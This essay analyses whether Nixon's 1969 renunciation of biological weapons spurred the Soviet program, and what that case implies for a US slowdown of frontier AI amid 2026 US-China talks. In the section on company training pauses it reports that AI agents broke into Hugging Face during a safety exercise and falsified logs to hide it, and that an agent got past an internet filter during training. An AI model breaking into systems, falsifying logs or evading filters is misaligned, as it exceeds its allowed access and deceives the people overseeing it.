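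China was a more urgent worry. In the summer of 1966 an estimated two million Chinese gathered along the Soviet border to support their government's territorial claims, and in 1969 the two armies fought there. Soviet officials began asking foreigners how they would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. Danilevich said the General Staff held three exercises in the Far East for every one in the West.

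If Soviet leaders wanted biological weapons mainly for a war with China, the United States could not have stopped them by keeping its own. But the former weapons scientists who named China as the target were not cleared to see the war plans. Zilinskas treats China as a possible additional reason for the Soviet program.

He ends his study by listing six factors behind the decision: the existing program, the civilian industry that could hide a larger program, the scientists' lobbying, the military's desire for Western technology, the balance of forces with the United States and China, and the good chance of keeping the work secret. Nixon's renunciation isn't on the list, though elsewhere in the study he calls Soviet distrust of it an important factor. That distrust seems to have mattered mainly because it removed a reason to stop.

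### Why Moscow doubted the renunciation

Nixon's decision could have led Soviet leaders to expand their program for either of two reasons. They may have believed the Americans were stopping and seen a chance to get ahead, or they may have believed the Americans were continuing in secret and wanted to match them. Critics of the renunciation usually have the first reason in mind, but most of the evidence concerns Soviet disbelief that the Americans were stopping.

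Some of the Soviet reasons for doubting the American renunciation were good. Bidgood and Revill found no sign that the United States had discussed the decision with the Soviet Union before announcing it. Nixon told the public that the weapons were unpredictable, but Soviet intelligence knew about the American field tests, according to a University of Maryland (2013) presentation of the history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas. If it also knew the results, it had reason to doubt his explanation and perhaps his promise. If Soviet spies had obtained NSDM 35, which still allowed some offensive research, they would have had another reason to doubt the promise.

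The Army did not begin destroying its stocks until July 1971, about twenty months after the announcement. Until then Moscow had to rely mostly on what Nixon had said. The destruction was very public, with American and foreign reporters watching. Bidgood and Revill quote Leitenberg and Zilinskas's judgment that Soviet diplomats and intelligence officers "unquestionably" had access to the information. But the Army could prove only that it had destroyed these stocks, and Smirnov suspected that the work had moved elsewhere.

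In August 1972 the United States let four Soviet officials, led by Health Minister Boris Petrovsky, visit former weapons laboratories that were being converted into a cancer research center. The conversion had hardly begun, so the visitors saw a building much as the Army had left it. Petrovsky complained afterward about the "superficiality" of the visit. Nicholas Wade, who reported on it for Science, wondered whether the Russians suspected that offensive research was still going on.

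The visit came too late to affect a decision made by the end of 1971, though a more convincing visit might have influenced the orders of 1973. Petrovsky's complaint is also hard to interpret, because his own ministry had facilities in the Soviet program. He may have been sincerely suspicious or just unwilling to give the Americans credit.

The KGB's briefings about a continuing American program are weak evidence of what the leadership believed, because the people briefed were already working on Soviet weapons and needed a reason to carry on. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the KGB and the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, saw the raw reports and would have known that the Americans had stopped. The two chiefs did not necessarily tell the generals and officials below them.

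The GRU also had an interest in making the threat look large. It often gave the General Staff greatly exaggerated figures on American forces, which the generals used to get money from the Politburo. A truthful report that the United States had closed its biological weapons program would have weakened the case for Smirnov's program. Anyone who doubted an alarming report had little independent information to challenge it with.

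Sergei Rogov, the director of a Moscow institute that studies the United States, told Western researchers that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances whatever the United States did to "prove it." If he was right, the generals did not see American restraint as an opportunity, because they did not believe it was real. But Rogov was speaking long afterward, and he was generalizing about a military whose members had disagreed about the program's value.

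Soviet diplomats seem to have paid more attention to the renunciation. In August 1970, American officials at the Geneva talks reported signs that Moscow might accept a separate treaty on biological weapons, which it had resisted until then. Bidgood and Revill think the renunciation helped cause this change. The Foreign Ministry may have been responding to American restraint while the General Staff prepared for a program it thought the Americans were hiding.

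### The disinformation operation

From 1965 the FBI and the Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research to mislead Soviet scientists. Leitenberg told Congress that the deception continued after Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and that the Soviets were then told the United States was secretly keeping an offensive biological program.

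The operation grew out of an earlier deception about nerve gas. In 1959 the FBI arranged for a Soviet naval attaché to meet Joseph Cassidy, an Army sergeant, who then pretended to spy for Moscow for about two decades. Ramsay's *Cold War Stories* reprints a newsletter's account of how Cassidy passed on material meant to lead Soviet chemists into fruitless research.

In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) linked the biological deception to another agent, Dmitri Polyakov, and asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever." Polyakov was a GRU officer who spied for the United States and eventually became a general. Sandy Grimes, a former CIA officer, described him as "absolutely at the top" (quoted in Blakemore, History.com). His GRU superiors had more reason to believe a report from him than one from an American sergeant they had recruited.

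The FBI and the Army had not told the National Security Council or the CIA about the operation. The Council and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the false messages stopped by the middle of that year. Leitenberg calls the operation "incomprehensibly foolish." It had contradicted the president's promise for more than a year, at about the time Ovchinnikov was writing his memorandum and Smirnov was trying to save his program.

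In their 2012 history, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the operation "a horrendous mistake," as the Federation of American Scientists reported, and thought it might have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the American program had never ended. A 2012 Bangor Daily News article quoted their view that it "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. At the least, according to the article, Soviet officials appear to have made more of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the Americans were doing the same.

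In 2014 Leitenberg told Congress that the operation had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the BWC on a massive scale. He based this on interviews with former Politburo staff, Foreign Ministry officials and senior scientists in the program. He also found no reference to the disinformation in the Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992. He added that Soviet intelligence had apparently never found a place where a secret American program could have existed.

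The two positions are compatible, because false reports could have led planners to order more anthrax within a program they would have expanded anyway. The claim about anthrax is tentative and does not rest on any published Soviet order that mentions the reports.

Leitenberg's negative conclusion also has limits. The Central Committee papers begin about fifteen years after the decision, and officials discussing what to do with their stockpiles in 1986 had no particular reason to mention a spy's report from 1970. Few of the people he interviewed could have known how the original decision was made. The lack of any mention in the papers still gives his conclusion some support, because officials who wanted to keep the program could have defended it with evidence of a secret American one.

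The newsletter that Ramsay reprints goes further and suggests that the deception encouraged Moscow to violate the BWC by making it believe that the United States was already doing so. This is less likely because the false messages stopped months before the treaty opened for signature. But Soviet officers might have kept believing the earlier reports, which the Americans could hardly have corrected without exposing their agents.

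If the disinformation contributed to the expansion, that is a poor argument against the renunciation, because Soviet planners would have been responding to an American program they thought still existed. The FBI and the Army would be to blame for making a real act of restraint look false.

### If the United States had kept its program

If General Wheeler had won the argument in November 1969, Pine Bluff would have stayed ready to produce agents, and scientists at Fort Detrick would probably have started using genetic engineering for weapons in the 1970s. Ovchinnikov could then have given the Politburo a true warning about American research. The GRU would have had a real program to report and exaggerate, and Smirnov's opponents could not have said that even the Americans had given up.

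The other pressures would have been much the same. Soviet biologists would still have needed money, and the General Staff would still have worried about China. American work had also encouraged earlier Soviet expansion. Some former Soviet weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that their government strengthened its program in the 1950s mainly because of an article and a book by Theodor Rosebury, who had run a laboratory in the American wartime program.

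The Soviet Union would therefore probably have expanded its program even if the United States had kept its own. It is harder to say how large the program would have become. Without the renunciation there might have been no BWC, and the Soviet government would have had less need to hide the work in civilian institutes. More of the work might have stayed in the Defense Ministry, where some officers preferred the older methods. But the government had kept its biological program secret since 1928, long before any treaty banned the weapons, so it might well have created something like Biopreparat anyway.

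Critics' best argument is that the American decision made surprise more valuable to the Soviet military. With an active weapons program, the United States would have had more specialists who could recognize Soviet work, and perhaps better vaccines and detectors. Soviet planners might then have expected less from a large investment. The effect was probably modest, because the United States kept its defensive research after 1969 and had known little about the Soviet program even while it had weapons of its own.

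A critic might also argue that Nixon should have kept the weapons for a few years and traded them for Soviet disarmament, which is a stronger proposal than keeping them forever. The trade would have required Moscow to accept inspections, which was unlikely in 1971, or the United States to give up real weapons for an unverified promise.

Nixon could more easily have improved the odds that the Soviet Union would end its program by making the American renunciation more credible. Bidgood and Revill recommend that governments discuss such steps privately with their rivals before announcing them, which Washington apparently did not do in 1969. The Army could also have started destroying its stocks sooner, and the White House could have made sure that no other agency was telling Moscow the opposite. The Soviet officers who wanted to end the program would then have had a better argument, though they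 might still have failed to persuade the others, especially if Rogov was right about the military's distrust.

### The documents that would settle the question

Ovchinnikov's memorandum would be the most useful document. If he told the Central Committee that the Americans had stopped and the Soviet Union could now get ahead, critics of the renunciation would have strong evidence that the expansion was a response to it. If he warned that the Americans were secretly continuing, the expansion would look more like a reaction to a program that no longer existed. If he wrote only about the weakness of Soviet biology, the memorandum would count against both explanations.

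Historians would also need the papers behind the 1971 edict, including any record of Smirnov's dispute with the officers who wanted to end the old program. The papers might show whether anyone cited Nixon, and whether the General Staff was close to ending the program before Ovchinnikov intervened. If those officers had nearly won for reasons unrelated to the United States, the scientists' lobbying would look decisive.

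The GRU and KGB reports from November 1969 to the end of 1971 would show what Soviet intelligence knew and what it told the leadership. Historians could compare them with the American disinformation messages. If a false claim from Polyakov appeared in a General Staff paper and then in an order for more anthrax, it would be hard to dispute that the disinformation influenced the order.

If the decree of August 1967 or the orders that followed it had already provided for new institutes and factories, the expansion began under President Lyndon Johnson, while the American program was still running, and the decision to end that program could not have started it. The Central Committee files that hold the decree are closed, and Zilinskas does not expect the Defense Ministry to open its archives while Putin or leaders like him are in power.

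## What the hidden Soviet program cost others

The causes of the Soviet expansion are uncertain because the archives are closed, but historians know much more about its effects. The program put Europe and China at risk in a war, caused fatal accidents at home, and left thousands of weapons specialists short of work when the Soviet Union collapsed. These harms count against Nixon's decision only if American biological weapons would have prevented them, and in most cases they would not have.

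### The danger in a war

The Soviet Union is not known to have used the program's weapons in war after 1972. The military harm was therefore a risk, and its size depended on what Soviet commanders planned and what their aircraft could reach.

NTI describes a Soviet doctrine, developed specifically against the United States, for striking some targets with nuclear weapons, some with biological weapons and some with both. Such a plan may have existed on paper, but Leitenberg reports that the delivery systems had limited range, so it posed little danger to Americans outside Alaska.

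Soviet biological weapons could reach Europe and China. Zilinskas reconstructs the plans for their use from what former weapons scientists had heard from officers. He thinks the Soviet Union would have had good reasons to use them against ports, airfields and supply depots in a European war with limited use of nuclear weapons. Commanders would probably have reserved lethal agents for military strongholds away from cities, to reduce the risk of nuclear escalation. In a purely conventional war, they would probably not have used biological weapons unless they were losing. In a war with China, smallpox could have spread to neighboring countries where few people were vaccinated.

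If this reconstruction is right, Soviet planners held back because they feared nuclear retaliation, which the United States could threaten without any biological weapons. The evidence is secondhand, but it agrees with what most of Nixon's advisers assumed in 1969. American biological weapons might have added a little deterrence in Europe, as an option between chemical and nuclear retaliation. They would have done nothing to protect China, which had its own nuclear arsenal and no American promise of protection.

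### Smallpox at Aralsk

In August 1971 a 24-year-old fisheries researcher came home to Aralsk, a city of about 50,000 people in Soviet Kazakhstan, after several weeks on a research ship in the Aral Sea. She had a fever and then a rash, and a local doctor prescribed antibiotics and aspirin. Her nine-year-old brother fell ill later that month. By early October ten people had caught smallpox. Three died, a young woman and two infants, all unvaccinated.

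These details come from a secret Soviet medical report, which *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan* (Tucker and Zilinskas, 2002) includes in translation. Doctors took about six weeks to recognize the disease. Health officials then vaccinated nearly 50,000 people in about two weeks, isolated hundreds on the edge of the city and stopped almost all travel in and out. The Soviet government did not tell the World Health Organization (WHO), although an international agreement required it to.

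In his 2016 study, Zilinskas dates the outbreak to 1972 and writes that the researcher infected 11 others, 5 of whom died. The earlier figures are more reliable because the officials who fought the outbreak recorded them at the time.

The ship had sailed near Vozrozhdeniye Island, the main Soviet test site for biological weapons, at the end of July. Alan Zelicoff, a physician at Sandia National Laboratories, calculated that this was about 13 days before the researcher fell ill, the average incubation period for smallpox. He concluded that a weapons test had infected her while she was working on deck. In a 2001 interview, Pyotr Burgasov, a Soviet general and former deputy health minister, had already blamed a test. Sergei Popov, a former Biopreparat scientist, supported Zelicoff in one of the expert comments that Tucker and Zilinskas collected, writing that he knew of smallpox weapons tests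 on the island in the early 1970s.

The Soviet report instead attributed the researcher's infection to one of the ports where the ship stopped, but she told Zelicoff that she had never gone ashore. Jack Woodall, an infectious disease specialist in Brazil, thought there was too little evidence to decide between a port and a weapons test. Smallpox was still present in Afghanistan and had spread to Iran in 1970. Soviet officials often hid epidemics, so their silence about this one does not prove a military cause. Burgasov was also an unreliable witness because he had helped spread the false story that tainted meat caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

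Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's Al Zelicoff searches for clues to Soviet super smallpox strain* acknowledges that no historical document describes an open-air smallpox test on the island in 1971. A test is still the most likely source, mainly because two people with inside knowledge of the Soviet system pointed to one and the timing fits.

Zelicoff also argued that the strain was unusually deadly and might partly resist the vaccine. Three of the ten patients had a rare form of smallpox that causes severe bleeding, and all seven survivors had been vaccinated. Donald Henderson, who had directed the worldwide campaign against smallpox, replied that ten cases were too few to show anything about the strain and that protection from a childhood vaccination fades over 20 or 30 years. Henderson had the better case, especially since health officials stopped the outbreak with the ordinary vaccine.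 According to the Los Angeles Times (2002), he also suggested that the researcher might have caught the disease naturally in a port.

Whatever its source, the outbreak cannot have resulted from the expansion that critics blame on Nixon, because it began several months before the date Leitenberg gives for the decision to expand, and before the BWC opened for signature. Soviet military scientists had been developing smallpox as a weapon since at least the 1960s, when the United States had its own biological arsenal.

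### How far a leak could have spread

Before anyone in Aralsk recognized the disease, the researcher had left to get married in Alma-Ata, then the capital of Kazakhstan. She doesn't seem to have infected anyone there. The next year, by contrast, a pilgrim who had caught smallpox in Iraq started an outbreak in Yugoslavia after returning home to Kosovo. In that outbreak, 175 people fell ill and 35 of them died.

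Both countries contained their outbreaks with vaccination and quarantine. Containment would have been harder after 1980, by which time the WHO's campaign had eradicated smallpox and governments were ending public vaccination. Soviet scientists kept working on the virus, and Popov says they were still trying to make it deadlier when the Soviet Union collapsed. A leak in the late 1980s could have brought smallpox back to a world where most children had no immunity and few young doctors had seen a case. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely this was, but it is the largest harm the program could have done in peacetime. The Soviet habit of hiding epidemics increased the danger, because foreign health officials might not have learned of an outbreak for weeks.

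The accidents that did happen were smaller. Dozens of people died at Sverdlovsk in 1979. In 1988 Nikolai Ustinov, who headed a division at Vector, pricked himself with a needle containing Marburg virus and died. A colleague infected with the same strain two or three years later survived. Bakyt Atshabar, the director of a Kazakh disease institute, blames weapons tests for the deaths of hundreds of thousands of saiga antelope in 1984 and 1989. Soviet officials blamed a bacterial disease, and they may have been right, because similar die-offs have happened since the test site closed.

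Everyone known to have died was a Soviet citizen, and American weapons could not have protected them from accidents in their own government's laboratories. If anything, the accidents are a reason for a country not to run such a program.

### Scientists and cultures after 1991

The collapse of the Soviet Union created a new danger, because the government could no longer pay many of the people who knew how to make the weapons. Vector lost about 3,500 employees between the late 1980s and 1994, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*, and Obolensk lost 54 percent of its staff between 1990 and 1996. Some of those who left might have sold their skills, or cultures of the organisms they had worked on.

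Iran tried to recruit scientists from the program. NTI cites press reports that Iranians had contacted more than a dozen Russian scientists and explicitly asked two of them to help produce biological weapons. At least five are suspected of having gone to Iran. In Russia, a company whose president had worked at Obolensk advertised strains of the bacterium that causes tularemia, genetically engineered to be more virulent.

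Fewer people left than Western governments had feared. In 1999 the US Defense Department estimated that about 300 former Biopreparat scientists had emigrated, though it is unclear how many of them knew anything useful about weapons. Leitenberg concludes that "virtually no proliferation apparently took place", but outsiders would have little chance of noticing if a scientist passed on knowledge without leaving home.

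Western aid probably helped. Between 1997 and 2009 the United States spent almost $800 million to reduce biological threats in the former Soviet republics, including about $100 million in Russia. The wider aid effort paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research and improved security at Vector and Obolensk. In 2002 the United States helped pay to destroy anthrax that the Soviet military had buried on Vozrozhdeniye Island in 1988 without fully sterilizing it. By then the Aral Sea had shrunk enough to join the island to the mainland, and local people were going there to scavenge for metal.

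The aid had limits. Russia did not consolidate its scattered collections of dangerous organisms, and in 2012 it announced that it would not renew the main American aid program.

The aid is the easiest cost to Americans to measure. It was partly a result of the program's expansion, since a smaller program would have left fewer scientists and sites to deal with. American weapons would have reduced this cost only if they had persuaded Moscow to build less, which they had not done after 1945.

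### Damage to the treaty, and the rule that survived

The Soviet Union faced few consequences for breaking the BWC. Tucker and Zilinskas note that other countries imposed no sanctions after the program came to light, and that the people who had run it faced no international condemnation. A government thinking of breaking the treaty could reasonably conclude that being caught would do it little harm.

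The violation also made later Russian work harder to trust. In 1992 Russia declared its past programs to the other parties but left out both Biopreparat and the Sverdlovsk accident. In 2014, when Russian officials announced experimental Ebola vaccines from the closed military laboratories, some American experts worried about what else those laboratories were doing with the virus. Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the situation in the former Soviet Union "ambiguous and unsatisfactory" in their history of the program, as the Federation of American Scientists reported.

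Even so, no state now claims to have biological weapons, and Russia denies having any. In 1938, civilian leaders in Moscow already considered Marshal Voroshilov's public threat a gross indiscretion, according to Zilinskas. Vladimir Putin came close to breaking the taboo in a 2012 article, in which he predicted that future weapons, including "genetic" ones, would have effects comparable to those of nuclear weapons but be more politically acceptable. His defense minister then promised to carry out the article's program, but neither man announced a biological weapon.

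Denying a weapons program is easy, and the Soviet Union did so while it built its factories. But a government that has to deny its weapons cannot sell them openly, and it has to pay for cover stories and worry about defectors. Nixon's decision probably strengthened the rule against biological weapons, because other governments could no longer point to an American arsenal to justify their own. This benefit is as hard to measure as the danger of a smallpox leak.

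### A simple model of restraint

Let v be the value to a state of having the weapon, including any attacks it deters. Let c be the total downside of having it, including expense, accidents and the risk that other countries imitate the program. Let d be the harm the state expects if its rival builds the weapon, allowing for the chance that the rival never uses it. Let D be how much the state's restraint changes the probability that the rival builds the weapon.

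If the state keeps the weapon, it gains v and pays c. It also faces some probability, p, that the rival builds anyway. If the state gives the weapon up, it loses v and saves c, but the probability that the rival builds becomes p + D. The two results are:

- Keeping the weapon: v − c − (p × d)
- Giving it up: −(p + D) × d

The harm the state would have faced anyway, p × d, appears in both lines and cancels out. Restraint saves c − v and adds D × d in expected harm, so it is the better choice when:

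c − v > D × d

Suppose v = 1, c = 3 and d = 20. These numbers are invented, and only their proportions matter. Restraint saves c − v = 2. Dividing 2 by 20 gives 0.10, so restraint is better unless it raises the probability of the rival's program by more than 10 percentage points. If the probability rises from 60 to 65 percent, restraint adds 1 in expected harm and is still worthwhile. If it rises to 75 percent, restraint adds 3 and is a mistake. If the weapon is worth 2 instead of 1, or the rival's program does twice as much harm, the threshold falls to 5 percentage points.

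Because p × d cancels out, only the danger that Nixon's decision added counts against him, not the size of the Soviet program by itself. Critics who say Moscow was always going to cheat weaken their own case. If the Soviet Union was already 90 percent likely to expand its program, American restraint could have added at most 10 percentage points to that likelihood, and with these numbers the worst result for restraint would be a tie. If the renunciation instead helped the Soviet officers who wanted to stop, D was negative, and restraint could have been right even if the weapons were worth slightly more than they cost.

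The model treats the rival's choice as yes or no, although the Soviet Union already had a program in 1969 and was deciding how far to expand it. Here, "building" has to mean building the second-generation program, and d has to mean the extra harm from it. The model also covers a single decision, while a real government can change its mind later, though it loses something by doing so. The result also depends on whose harm counts. A government that cares only about its own citizens would leave the deaths at Sverdlovsk out of d, but it should still use them to estimate the accident risk in its own c.

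Extreme risks are the most serious difficulty. If a rival's program might start a worldwide epidemic, d could be 2,000 instead of 20, and the threshold would fall to a tenth of a percentage point. Nobody can estimate a rival's intentions that precisely. The risk of an epidemic would also raise c, because the state's own laboratories could leak, so a very large danger is not by itself a reason to keep the weapon.

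### Which disputes are about which number

Much of the argument over 1969 becomes clearer once each dispute is matched with the quantity it would change.

| Dispute | Quantity |
|---|---|
| Would retaliation with disease come too late to matter? | v |
| Would American biological weapons have deterred an attack in Europe? | v |
| Did the Pacific trials show that the weapons worked reliably? | v |
| Would American research have helped poorer countries to build their own? | c |
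| Could Soviet weapons reach American cities? | d |
| Did Soviet leaders see the renunciation as an opening, a trick or a reason to stop? | D |
| Would Ovchinnikov have won support for his plan anyway? | D |

General Wheeler and Lee DuBridge's disagreement over deterrence in November 1969 was about v. Meselson's warning about cheap weapons concerned c, and it becomes stronger the better the weapons work. Regis called the renunciation naive because the Soviet program continued. His argument requires a large D, but the continuation of a program that already existed does not make D large. Tucker's reply, that many more states would otherwise have sought the weapons, is about c. Regis and Tucker could therefore agree on every fact about the Soviet program and still disagree about Nixon's decision.

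The American records support a low but nonzero v. The evidence about D is indirect and suggests a small effect. The false messages the FBI and the Army sent to Moscow belong in D only if one treats them as part of the American policy of restraint.

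## What the case implies for one country slowing AI

Nixon's advisers could give up biological weapons without trusting Moscow because they thought the weapons were worth little to the United States. Hardly anyone in Washington thinks that about frontier AI. A government that slows AI gives up something it values, so it has to care much more than Nixon did about what its rival does.

### The fear of handing over the lead

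President Trump holds that the United States must not slow down AI. When he hosted Chinese President Xi Jinping in September 2026, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A few days later he promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

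David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China," so "every month counts." 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him and explains the underlying fear that an authoritarian government could end up building the most powerful technology in history. If that government also had weaker safeguards, an American slowdown would move the risk of an accident abroad rather than reduce it.

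The Soviet case gives this argument some support, since the Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons and then expanded its program. But the argument about AI doesn't depend on bad faith, because China has not promised to slow down. China could also sell and use a better model openly, while the Soviet Union had to hide its weapons, so they had no deterrent value.

### Slowing down within the lead

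Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, accepts much of Trump's premise. His September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" called for slower progress but warned that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead." In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes this warning and Amodei's advice to keep the lead as large as possible. Amodei and Trump agree about the danger from China but disagree about whether the United States can spare any of its lead for safety.

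Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, doubts that the US government would ever decide its lead was big enough to slow down. On a visit to Washington, Qian asked people who wanted a bigger lead first how big it had to be, and nobody had a clear answer, so a slowdown that depends on reaching that lead may never begin.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States could regulate AI on its own and probably stay ahead. It puts Chinese companies six to seven months behind, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. Chinese companies train models on the output of American ones (distillation), adopt methods that American companies have already proved, and buy the same training material more cheaply. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have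 less to copy and would slow down too, whether or not Beijing wanted them to.

ChinaTalk also argues that a country that gives up a large share of its computing power loses less ground than one might expect, because each step up in capability requires several times more of it. The United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power as China, or four doublings, according to 80,000 Hours. If it gave up half, it would still have eight times as much, or three doublings. The real margin is smaller, because several American companies share the total and use much of it to serve customers.

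ChinaTalk considers two policies. Limiting computing power, or the use of AI to do AI research, would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. Holding finished models back from release for longer might not shrink the lead at all, because Chinese companies would have to wait longer to learn from them. ChinaTalk concedes that this second policy would not slow the growth of capabilities.

Biological weapons offer a parallel. Leitenberg found that most Soviet research followed something visible in the American program, but the Soviet program kept growing for almost twenty years after the American one closed, so followers can learn to work without a leader. The estimate of 13 to 14 months applies to Chinese companies as they are now, and they might do better after a year of having to develop their own methods.

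### What changed between September and December 2026

At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents, but their governments could not agree on a name for the talks. In announcements printed in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue," using the term Trump prefers, and the Chinese State Council called them the "AI Dialogue." Both described the purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits.

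In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. The incident channel will need more preparation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the two countries could achieve.

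Trump and Xi met again on November 19, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Their dispute over American restrictions on advanced chips remained unsettled.

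On November 30 Amodei went further than he had in September. He announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and he asked Congress for a legal speed limit. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, replied within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence. By December the heads of two leading American companies were asking for limits that the US president opposed, and neither government had offered to slow down.

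### How rivals answered three earlier initiatives

Xi has appealed for coordination, so China might follow if the United States slowed AI first. Bidgood and Revill tested whether a rival follows such an example by comparing the 1969 renunciation with two later cases in which one superpower acted first.

In August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to do the same. The Soviet halt lasted about 19 months, during which the United States carried out more than 20 tests. President Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had finished their own tests, and that a joint halt would keep the Americans from catching up. His officials also remembered a 1958 moratorium that the Soviets had abruptly abandoned three years later. The offer looked like propaganda because Gorbachev had written to Reagan only a day before announcing it publicly.

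In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that he would eliminate all American ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove others from ships, whatever the Soviet Union did. Before the televised announcement, he sent a diplomat to brief Gorbachev and then telephoned him. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Some Soviet officials doubted that the offer was genuine, but the country's economy was failing, and one estimate put the savings from the cuts at 11 billion roubles.

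| Initiative | State of weapons development | Cost and visibility | Trust beforehand | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | Small American arsenal of disputed value | Public destruction, but only from July 1971 | Low | A treaty in 1972 and a secret Soviet expansion |
| Soviet halt to nuclear tests, 1985 | The United States was building new weapons; Soviet modernization had slowed | Easy to reverse | Low but improving | No American halt; talks on testing from 1986 |
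| American nuclear initiatives, 1991 | Both sides had mostly finished modernizing | Deep cuts, including the destruction of weapons | High | Similar Soviet cuts within eight days |

Bidgood and Revill conclude that a rival is more likely to reciprocate when weapons development has leveled off on both sides, when the first step requires a real sacrifice and is hard to reverse, and when the two governments already trust each other somewhat. They warn that three cases are too few to support a general rule. All three cases also involve the same two countries, and because all the favorable conditions were present in 1991, nobody can tell which mattered most.

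The effect of the 1969 renunciation on the Soviet Union is hard to judge because the Soviet Foreign Ministry moved toward the American position while the military prepared to expand its program. An observer in 1972 would have counted the renunciation as a success, because the Soviet Union had just signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Anyone judging whether China has reciprocated an American AI slowdown could make the same mistake by looking only at what Chinese diplomats say.

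### A company's pause of weeks

Companies have already tried the mildest form of restraint, pausing some of their own training. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it, VOA reports. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, an agent got past an internet filter during training, and OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). By then, Anthropic had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

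Anthropic's delay in November differed in that, by Amodei's account, no incident had prompted it. The company postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. It used the time to strengthen security and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were to follow. Smaller research projects continued.

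These pauses show that a company will stop for weeks while its rivals carry on. They are much weaker evidence of what it would do if stopping meant falling behind for good. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The November delay is compatible with that policy, because six weeks is a limited loss and Anthropic decides for itself when to resume.

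No competitor is known to have responded with its own delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's proposals, points out that Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and November 18. Anthropic had been speeding up before the delay. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) cited a finding that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier.

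This is roughly what one would expect from Bidgood and Revill's conditions. AI development has not leveled off, a company can end its pause at any time, and outsiders cannot see a training run that has not started. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial," since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a real loss for Anthropic, but a Chinese company has no reason to give up anything in return.

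A short pause can be worthwhile even if other countries don't reciprocate. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make the weights, the numbers that make up a finished model, harder to steal. If a Chinese company stole the weights of the best American model, it could close the gap at once. A six-week pause spent preventing that might protect more of the lead than it gives up.

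### A national cap on frontier training

A government could limit how much computing power any company may use to train a model, or require companies to wait between stages of development. Amodei proposes a waiting period because he worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors with no human involved. Anthropic already keeps each new frontier model out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend it.

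A delay of two to three months is about a third to a half of a lead of six and a half months. The lead would shrink by less than that, because researchers could keep working with older models while they waited. But the delay would recur with every generation of models, so the total loss would depend on how much each new model speeds up work on the next. If AI research becomes largely automated, the loss could be large.

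A cap written into law would meet one of Bidgood and Revill's conditions better than a company's pause does, because it would cost the whole industry money, Congress would have to vote to undo it, and foreign governments could read its terms. The other conditions are missing. American and Chinese companies are building more capable systems as fast as they can, and the two governments are still arguing over chips.

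Gorbachev's moratorium is therefore a better guide to a cap than Bush's initiatives. Reagan suspected that the Soviets wanted to freeze the competition at a moment that suited them, and Chinese officials could suspect the same of a country that is ahead. Gorbachev waited 19 months without the United States halting its own tests in return. An American cap that went unanswered for 19 months would last almost three times as long as a six-and-a-half-month lead.

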